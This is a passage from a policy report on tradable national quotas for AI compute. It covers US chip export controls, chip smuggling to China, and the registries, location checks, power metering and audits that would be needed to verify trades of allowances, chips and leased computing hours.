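A state that leaves after buying allowances poses a different problem. It doesn't need them outside the treaty, so an exit clause could return the unused ones to the seller. But if North used all 80 units in January and left in February, there would be nothing to return. The treaty could release imported allowances in monthly instalments, so that if North left at the end of June, it would have used at most 15 of the 30 it imported.

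Under the EU–Swiss agreement, the link between the two carbon markets ends six months after one side gives notice. The other side can suspend the link for three months of that time, during which companies can trade allowances from the other market but not surrender them. A company with enough chips could finish several large training runs in six months, so a compute treaty should freeze imported allowances on the day a state gives notice. Such a clause can only take away allowances, and the departing state keeps its chips and every model it has trained.

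### One system from the start, or several linked later

RGGI is the best example of a market that several governments designed as one. Its states took six years to go from first talks in 2003 to trading in 2009. California and Québec took about as long to plan and link their separate markets, and the EU and Switzerland took twice as long. Britain and the EU may need less than three years from their decision to link, but Britain had already spent sixteen years in the EU's market.

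If states start with separate markets, each can introduce a cap without waiting for the others to agree on quotas, and can find out whether its way of counting compute works. If one market collapses, the others survive. But companies and finance ministries get used to their own rules, and every later change costs somebody money.

Delay would also do much more harm with compute than with carbon. If the world's computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would increase about 1,300-fold during six years of negotiations. States should therefore agree on the parts that are hardest to change later (the unit, the performance ratings for chips and the minimum penalty) before any of their markets open. They could then leave the markets unlinked for years or even permanently. Separate national caps would still limit total compute, and rivals would give up only the gains from trading with each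 other.

The United States and Europe would be the most likely to link first. If American companies then bought European allowances, China would see American use rise above the quota it had agreed to, even though the combined American and European total had not changed. A treaty with China would need to cap each state's total use, including use covered by imported allowances. Otherwise, China might treat the first transatlantic purchase as a breach.

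## US export limits on AI chips as an existing form of national compute quota

The United States limits how many AI chips other countries can buy, although no treaty gives any country a compute quota. It can do this alone because American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and because its export rules also apply to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. For restricted sales, exporters need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department. The bureau can therefore set something like a quota through the licences it grants.

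### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped AI chip imports for most countries. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy none. The caps applied to the middle tier, which included all other countries.

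The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,840 (990 × 16). The cap for each middle-tier country covered the three years from 2025 to 2027. The law firm Perkins Coie puts it at 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 H100s. That is about 0.25% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimates.

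The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes three ways to get more chips than a country's basic cap allowed. A government could double the cap by signing an agreement with the United States. Any company could import about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, so thirty shell companies could have imported as many chips in one year as the cap allowed over three. Large cloud companies could apply for trusted status if they met strict security and reporting standards.

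Trusted companies could put at most 7% of their own compute in any one middle-tier country and 25% in the whole tier. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. A company with 5 million H100-equivalents, about what Google had at the end of 2025, could have installed 350,000 in a single middle-tier country, seven times the country's own cap of 50,000. An Indian company without trusted status would have had to share India's 50,000 with every other such buyer there. The rule therefore limited who could own compute in a country much more than it limited the total amount there.

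The caps also ignored the size of countries. India had the same cap as Iceland, and Carnegie expected India to reach it quickly, while most countries would have stayed below theirs. With tradable quotas, Iceland could have sold its unused share to India. Under the Diffusion Rule, Iceland had nothing to sell, because the cap only limited American exports and gave the importing country no rights.

### Withdrawal

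On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule, would not enforce it in the meantime and would issue a replacement later, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The bureau said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Chip companies had protested, as had India and Israel, which were in the middle tier. The tiers also split the European Union's single market, with Germany in the top tier and Poland in the middle one.

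The Bureau of Industry and Security left the Diffusion Rule in place but unenforced for another eighteen months, and companies disagreed about what still applied. Quartz (2026) reported concern that Chinese AI companies had used the gap to obtain advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In May 2026 the bureau issued guidance that, under a requirement older than the Diffusion Rule, companies headquartered in China needed a licence wherever they operated (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). To avoid such a gap, a compute treaty would need to keep the old quotas in force until new ones replaced them.

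### H200 sales to China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory. It has about 32% more processing power than the best Chinese chip, Huawei's 910C, according to *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026). On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began considering export applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the United States raised tariffs on chips of the same performance at the same time.

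The volume limit caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States, according to Pillsbury, another law firm. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of the chips. The buyer must screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, and the exporter must list remote users from China and several other countries.

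This kind of limit rises with American sales. Every two H200s that Nvidia ships in the United States allow it to ship one to China. If each Chinese sale earned $10,000 in profit, Nvidia could cut its price to American customers by up to $5,000 a chip to win extra sales and be no worse off.

Phillips-Robins and Tan calculate that the limit could allow up to 2 million sales, and Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than that. Two million H200s would have roughly tripled the compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. But very few arrived. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress of "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in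 Small Shipments* (2026).

American licences allowed each of the two companies to buy up to about 100,000 H200 chips, but they had taken only a tenth of their allowance. The main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants the country to rely on its own chips and was approving imports one case at a time, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Most of each company's allowance also had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that this meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run the chips. Nvidia continued to forecast no data-centre revenue from China, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*.

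These figures show that companies' orders alone are not a reliable measure of demand for compute quotas. ByteDance might want to buy allowances from an American company, but the Chinese government could refuse to let it depend on a supply that the US government controls.

### Limiting China's total compute

Phillips-Robins and Tan accept that the Trump administration will sell chips to China and ask how it could do so without losing the American lead. They estimate that the United States has between 9 and 12 times as much AI compute as China. They would let American companies sell only chips no better than those China can mass-produce, and only in quantities that keep the ratio at about 8 or 9 to 1.

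They call the 50% rule a step in the right direction but probably too generous, and warn that extending it to more powerful chips would shrink the American lead further. Suppose the United States has 10 units of compute and China has 1. If the United States adds 10 units in a year and China buys the 5 that the rule allows, the totals become 20 and 6, and the ratio falls from 10 to about 3.3, even if China makes no chips of its own.

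Under a target of 8 to 1, the limit on sales depends on how many chips China already has. If the United States had 10 million H100-equivalents and China had 1 million, China's limit would be 1.25 million, so American companies could sell it 250,000. If Chinese factories made that many, sales would stop. The target is much closer to a national quota on the stock of chips than the H200 rule is, because it counts chips from every source. It still wouldn't set a fixed cap, since China's limit would double whenever the American stock doubled.

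The weak point is the estimate of how many chips China makes. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. If all of these were 910Cs, the estimates would differ by about 450,000 H100-equivalents, more than the total available for sale in the example. An error would also matter for years because the chips stay in use that long. Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest choosing a more cautious ratio if the greater danger is underestimating China.

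John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, prefers to allow sales only when the American lead is at least 10 to 1, based on a yearly estimate by the intelligence agencies. Phillips-Robins and Tan reply that these agencies are not set up to make commercial estimates, and that one wrong figure could lead the government to approve or block a year's orders by mistake. A negotiated quota could avoid some of this guesswork if both states agreed to declare their chips and let inspectors count them.

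### Renting chips abroad

The United States restricted which chips Chinese companies could buy but still allowed them to rent access to those chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the view in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese developer could therefore use chips it could not legally buy if they were in, for example, a Malaysian data centre.

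Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates that strict controls on remote access and smuggling, and an end to H200 licences, would raise the American lead over the compute available to Chinese firms from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. This implies that about half of the compute those firms could otherwise use that year would come through these three channels. The paper does not give a separate figure for rented compute.

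The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote, closed much of the gap when it took effect on 19 November 2026, with public comments open for 60 days. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

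Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the licensing threshold at 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s, in a single data centre or several linked to work as one. An operator that starts with other customers and later takes on Chinese ones above the threshold needs a licence for the change of use. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau decides each case individually and exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

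The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the monthly reports are filed. Finally, the rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule.

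A Chinese company can still do a good deal below the threshold. At 40% of full speed, 760 H100s would take about four months to do the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3. Because the limit applies to each data centre or linked group, a company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. That would be awkward for a single training run, which needs fast connections between chips, but would work well for answering customers' questions.

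| Limit | What it counts | Amount | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule | Chips exported to each middle-tier country, outside the exceptions | About 50,000 H100s over three years | Never enforced, now rescinded |
| H200 licensing | Shipments of one product to China and Macau | Half of shipments to US customers | In force |
| Phillips-Robins and Tan | All AI compute in China | One eighth or one ninth of the US total | Proposal |
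| Remote-access rule | Compute a data centre provides to Chinese and other restricted companies | About 760 H100s without a licence | In force |

### Leases and bargaining

Chinese companies' use of rented chips suggests that a cap on ownership alone would not hold for long. If a compute treaty counted only the chips inside each country, a company that had used up its quota could rent chips abroad. If the treaty counted chips by owner, the company could rent from a foreign owner. American regulators focused first on where chips went, then on who owned them, and then on who used them.

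Renting is also a weaker substitute than it looked in 2025. A company that rents chips can lose access when another government changes its rules, while one that owns chips usually keeps them. Phillips-Robins and Tan note that DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that reached China before the United States tightened its controls in 2023. A state selling compute allowances would therefore prefer to lease them, and the buyer would want a permanent transfer or a lower price.

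One of Rhodium Group's scenarios resembles a leasing market between the United States and China. The United States lets Chinese companies rent compute, but only through large American cloud companies, and its lead over China falls from 7 times in 2027 to between 3 and 5 times in 2030, depending on how many chips China can make. America would earn rent and could cut off access in a crisis. Beijing's treatment of the H200 makes it doubtful that it would let its companies become so dependent.

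The Diffusion Rule also shows how a state can sell quota for policy concessions rather than money. A country could double its cap by reaching an agreement with Washington, and Carnegie suggests asking for more, such as lower trade barriers from India or an end to Gulf investment in Chinese AI. A state that sells quota this way has good reason to forbid resale. Suppose India would make trade concessions worth $300 million for permission to import another 30,000 chips. If Iceland could sell India its unused share for $50 million, India would buy from Iceland and keep its trade barriers.

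Bargaining country by country is slow, however. The Biden administration took months to help arrange one deal between Microsoft and G42, an Emirati company, and Carnegie doubts that the government has enough staff to negotiate dozens of them well. Tradable quotas would replace many of these negotiations with purchases, but the government would lose the leverage that negotiating gives it.

### Limits without consent

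The countries that these rules restrict never agreed to them, so the rules are limited evidence of how a treaty would work. China breaks no promise when its companies rent chips abroad or when Huawei increases production. A treaty quota would also count chips made in China, whereas export limits do not, so every restriction gives China another reason to make its own. Even in Rhodium Group's scenario of strict enforcement, the American lead in 2030 could range from 5 to 17 times, depending mainly on Chinese chip production.

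Third countries such as Malaysia have no treaty duty to stop their data centres from serving Chinese customers, so the United States threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. States that had accepted their own quotas would have more reason to enforce them, particularly if they could sell any unused quota.

The United States also does not limit itself. It can buy as many chips as it likes, and under both the H200 rule and the ratio proposal, American growth raises the amount China may have. A treaty would need to limit the United States as well, and an American president would find that much harder to accept than a limit on another country.

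Quota holders would also need more stable rules than the United States has provided. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the US government introduced country caps, abandoned them, opened H200 sales to China and restricted remote access. Few companies would pay much for a five-year compute allowance if the government that issued it could change the terms every few months.

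## Checking transfers of chips, allowances and computing hours

Under a fixed quota, inspectors compare each holder's compute use with a limit that stays the same all year. With trade, the limit changes after every sale. A holder complies if

use ≤ quota + allowances bought − allowances sold

When B sells A 20 allowances, inspectors have to enforce a lower limit on B, allow A a higher one, and make sure that nobody counts the same 20 units twice. A registry that is secure against theft can record these limits exactly, but inspectors still have to measure how much compute each party uses, in data centres whose owners may not want them there.

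Trade also requires more accurate measurement. Suppose B has 50 allowances and uses 30 units. Without trade, B is 20 units below its limit, so a rough estimate of its use is good enough. If B sells its 20 spare allowances, its limit falls to 30, and a small measurement error can hide a breach. Trade also gives B a motive to understate its use. Hiding 5 units would gain it nothing under a fixed quota, but with trade it could sell 5 more allowances, which would bring in 250 at a price of 50 each.

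### Selling an allowance

Suppose states A and B each have 50 allowances for the year, and B wants to sell A 20 of them without moving any chips. Inspectors first read B's meters, because B can sell only allowances it has not used. If B has used 10, it can sell 20 and still have 20 left. If it has used 35, it can sell only 15. The registry then moves the numbered allowances from B's account to A's in a single entry, so that they are never in both accounts or in neither. After a sale of 20, A may use a total of 70 allowances that year and B may use 30.

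The hard part is confirming, after the sale, that B leaves two fifths of its capacity idle, because it still has chips that can do 50 units of work a year. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) judged that states could already verify an agreement to share AI chips, as long as the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. It judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. By that assessment, a sale in which no hardware moves is harder to check than a shipment of chips.

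The simplest solution is for B to switch off 40% of its chips and let inspectors seal them. If B wants to keep all its chips available, inspectors need to measure what the chips do. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a sensor that measures the electric current flowing into a GPU. Kimpson trained a model on the current during permitted work (inference or idling), then used it to flag anything different. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows containing forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. Used as a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds.

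The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If that rate held across 10,000 GPUs with a sensor each, inspectors would get about 27,000 false alarms a day. Between rival states, each alarm could start a dispute. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends finding the typical causes of false alarms before deployment and agreeing on how much more an operator must reveal at each stage of an investigation. Kimpson's method also depends on an honest sample of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the sample, the monitor can later miss training while appearing to work normally. The monitor also identifies only the type of work, but checking an allowance requires a count of operations.

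Other engineers want to record the data that passes through a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a way for an operator to prove that it ran no undeclared work. A verifier could then repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results. The engineering firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot of such a system on one rack of Nvidia H200s. In another small trial, the start-up Lucid Computing is testing similar tools on racks of H100 servers while a government-funded team tries to defeat them. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), an overview by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that the tools are not ready to deploy and that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down.

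### Selling and shipping chips

A cap on the stock of chips requires a different check. Suppose B sells A 10,000 H100s along with the allowances to own them. Inspectors compare the serial numbers with the registry, seal the containers and mark the chips as in transit. The chips should count against B's quota until inspectors at A's data centre have read the same serial numbers, and against A's quota after that. If only 9,800 arrive, the other 200 still count against B's quota until B finds them or proves that they were destroyed. This rule keeps every chip in transit counted against a quota and gives B a reason to choose a reliable carrier.

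When two countries keep separate records of the same trade, the records can disagree, as happens in ordinary trade statistics. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A shared registry would have revealed the discrepancy as soon as the first shipment was missing.

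Inspectors need to know that chips stay in place after delivery. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared five kinds of location check. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, explained in an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only physical inspections and "ping-based" checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Inspections by post or video, for example, were not secure enough.

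In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Kuala Lumpur could use this to show that a chip is not in mainland China. Researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks did. But a ping shows only where a chip is, so inspectors would still need other evidence of who was using it. If a chip stops replying, someone has to go and look for it.

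IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining timing checks with a central chip registry and considers a software version feasible and fairly cheap. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of location check on exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it.

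The bill, still under negotiation in mid-November, would give the government up to a year after enactment to require these checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that it allows "periodic" site audits as one option without requiring them to be random or at short notice. An operator that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. Random visits also need staff, and according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the Bureau of Industry and Security has very few to spare.

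### How many chips go missing

Nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers have taken to China. Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 in 2024 and 2025. Court cases and journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum for the total. Researchers at the think tanks Epoch AI and CNAS have used statistical models to estimate the rest. Feldgoise points out that these estimates depend heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. The true total is twice the known amount if investigators have found half of the smuggling, and ten times the known amount if they have found a tenth.

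The Malaysian figures are a partial check on that estimate. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents chips to Chinese customers, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips for about $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 each. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap between the Chinese and Malaysian records would be about 95,000 chips through a single route, or around a fifth of the 450,000. Trade records can disagree for innocent reasons, but *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) also used Chinese government records and company data, and found that restricted chips probably still reach China by several routes.

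A treaty should not rely on a manufacturer to audit its own customers. Megaspeed's chips, for example, have been hard to count. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that an audit by Nvidia in late 2025 located about 86,000 of them and failed to find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to the Senate in December 2026 but gave no figure for how many chips had gone to Megaspeed.

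Plan A, the scenario with national caps on chips and robots, aims much higher. The United States and China would track 98.5% of chips by keeping them in audited "whitesites" and opening their systems to each other, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a news summary. This figure is the AI Futures Project's target for a treaty that does not exist, not a measurement. The summary allows one to two years for developing the verification technology.

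The remaining 1.5% would still be a lot of compute, equal to about 300,000 H100s at the end of 2025. At 40% of full speed, those chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about ten days. If they were all in China, they would add nearly 30% to what Chinese companies owned. If each of the 450,000 chips in the smuggling estimate matched an H100, they would make up over 2% of the world total, more than the 1.5% target.

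A treaty might do better than export controls, because China would have agreed to the rules and inspectors could follow chips from the factory. But it would have to deal with chips already missing when it began. A state that held many of these could sell its allowances and keep computing on hardware no inspector knew about.

### Renting hours in a third country

Suppose a Chinese developer rents 10,000 H100s for 1,000 hours in a Malaysian data centre owned by an American company. At 40% of full speed, the chips perform about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which takes 14 allowances of 10^24 FLOP each. The treaty could deduct these from the quota of Malaysia, the United States or China, as long as all three follow the same rule.

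When a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia from an American company, the computing hours should count against the developer's quota, because the developer gets the trained model. If they counted against Malaysia's quota, Chinese and American companies could escape their own quotas by renting chips there, and Malaysian companies would have fewer allowances left. If they counted against the American quota, each lease would amount to an unrecorded sale of American allowances to China. If the treaty caps the stock of chips, the American company should still need allowances to own the chips, since it keeps them after the lease ends.

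The data-centre operator should be the one to surrender the allowances, because it controls the machines. The lease would then work as follows.

1. The operator identifies the developer and the company that ultimately controls it.
2. The developer moves 15 allowances into a locked account for this lease, one more than it expects to need.
3. The registry confirms the deposit, and the operator starts the job.
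4. The operator and the developer report the hours separately, and an auditor compares both reports with the site's own meters.
5. The operator surrenders 14 allowances, and the registry returns the last one to the developer.
6. China adds the 14 units to its reported use. The American and Malaysian reports list the hours as leased out and count them as zero.

The auditor needs the meters because the two companies could both gain by underreporting hours and sharing the money saved on allowances. If the operator cannot show who ordered a job, it should have to surrender its own allowances, so that every hour is counted and the operator has a good reason to check its customers. For a chatbot with millions of users, the company selling the service should surrender the allowances, since its users could hardly all open registry accounts.

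The real customer can be hard to identify. The American remote-access rule looks at where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, which may not reveal who controls the company. In November 2023, three weeks after the United States barred chip sales to companies headquartered in China, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new Singapore company. McGuire reports that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider four days later, with no customers and almost no money. The Chinese company Alibaba became its main customer and, according to Grunewald, reportedly lent it money with its Malaysian business as security. Counting computing against the quota of the registered owner's country would have assigned Megaspeed's use to Singapore. Using the customer's country instead would have assigned most of Alibaba's share to China, without having to settle who owned Megaspeed.

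Each tool helps with some of these transactions more than others.

| Tool | Sale of an allowance | Sale of chips | Lease of hours | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry and inspections | Confirm balances and seals | Confirm departure and arrival | Confirm which chips are on site | Methods exist, but staff and access are lacking |
| Ping-based location checks | Little use | Show whether chips have moved | Show that chips are at the declared site | Probably feasible soon |
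| Customer identification | Confirms who holds the account | Confirms the buyer | Shows whose quota to charge | In use, but weak against hidden owners |
| Metering of electricity and data | Shows whether the seller cuts its use | Little use | Measures the work done | Experiments and pilots |
| Independent audit of company logs | Checks the seller's total | Little use | Compares both parties' records | Proposed |

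### What an audit might measure

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed verified compute allocation disclosures, a system for the last row of the table. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that auditors would have to establish that the compute they can see does what the company claims, and that the company has no compute they cannot see. A week later, Larsen and Dean described the procedure.

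Each company would log every job with its GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. It would convert the hours to a common unit, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the totals. In the example disclosure, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to classifiers that look for misuse and 4% to other research. Another 2% serves customers but also feeds into training, and 7% is idle.

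Such records would be useful for checking trades, even though their purpose is to slow AI research. If B has sold 40% of its capacity, its disclosures should show at least that share of its compute idle. If B rents out chips instead, the account named in its log should match the one the allowances came from.

Larsen and Dean do not think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%. This is their own estimate for a proposed system, and they say they published quickly and are not very confident in any one detail. The estimate also covers the sorting of research into categories. A market in training allowances would still need that step, but a market in total compute could skip it and might achieve a smaller error.

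### When the error is larger than the sale

Suppose a holder normally uses its full quota of 100 units and sells allowances for 3 of them, so it should now use 97. If the audit can be wrong by 6% in either direction, a holder that uses 97 will get a reading between about 91 and 103. If it ignores the sale and still uses 100, the reading will fall between 94 and 106. A reading of 98 could come from either case, so inspectors cannot tell whether the seller cut its use.

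For an audit with a maximum error e, written as a fraction, the two ranges stop overlapping only when the sale is larger than this share of the quota:

smallest verifiable sale = 2e/(1 + e)

With a measurement error of 6%, inspectors can be sure of catching a holder that sells quota without cutting its use only if it sells more than 11.3% of its quota. This threshold falls to 5.8% with an error of 3%, and to 2% with an error of 1%.

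More frequent audits would reduce only random errors. If a company published 26 reports a year and their errors were random and independent, the error in the yearly total would shrink from 6% to about 1.2%, and inspectors could detect a sale of 3% of the quota. But a hidden data centre or a wrong conversion factor pushes every report in the same direction, so more reports would not reduce the error. Inspectors can do more by adding up a holder's sales over the year. Five sales of 3% are each too small to check alone, but together they make up 15% of the quota.

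The authority could also require sellers to keep a margin for error. Suppose a holder has 100 allowances and its measured use for the year is 80. If meters can read up to 6% too low, its true use could be as high as 80/0.94, or about 85, so it should be able to sell only 15 allowances, not 20. As meters improved, the margin would shrink and holders could sell more.

### Simpler rules for trade

Checking would cost money and expose secrets, so some trades may not justify it. In the original example, A and B gain 400 by trading 20 units, because the gap between what a unit is worth to each of them starts at 40 and shrinks by 2 with each unit traded. If the gap started at 6 instead, they would trade only 3 units and gain 9. Small trades are therefore worth very little and are also hard to check. If verifying a transfer costs 50, a trade has to exceed about 7 units, or 14% of B's quota, for the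 gain to cover that cost. This is slightly more than the smallest sale that an audit with a 6% error could verify.

A minimum trade size would therefore do little harm to the market. One trade of 20 units leaves a gain of 350 after the cost of checking, while ten trades of 2 units would cost 500 to check and lose money. But large trades are also the ones that could let a buyer train a much more powerful model, so a minimum size makes sense only alongside a limit on holdings.

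Fixed trading dates would reduce the cost further. Inspectors could read every holder's meters and count every chip on the same day, so one set of readings would serve all the trades and nobody could present the same chips at two sites. But trades would have to wait for the next date. If a breakthrough just after the January date made each unit worth 20 more to A, ten more units should move from B to A, and waiting a year would lose 100. A second date in July would save about half of that, which only just covers the cost of another check. One or two dates a year would probably be enough for trade between states, although companies within one country could trade more often under their own government's supervision.

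Leases restricted to monitored sites are also easier to check than sales of allowances. If A buys an allowance from B, inspectors have to prove that B's chips are idle. But if A rents B's chips, A's work occupies them and B cannot use the same hours, so inspectors need the meters only to confirm whose work is running. If A is B's rival, it might fear that B would copy its model, which is a reason to put the chips in a neutral country. Harack and colleagues suggest a scheme that might protect such secrets. Data centres would have special verification hardware, and a separate facility that both sides had inspected would check the work without revealing it. The researchers think states could build this within a few years with a serious effort.

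Until new verification technology is ready, rival states that wanted to trade could start with sales in which the seller switches off chips and inspectors seal them. Inspectors could check the seals in person, but the chips would sit idle when the buyer might have rented them.
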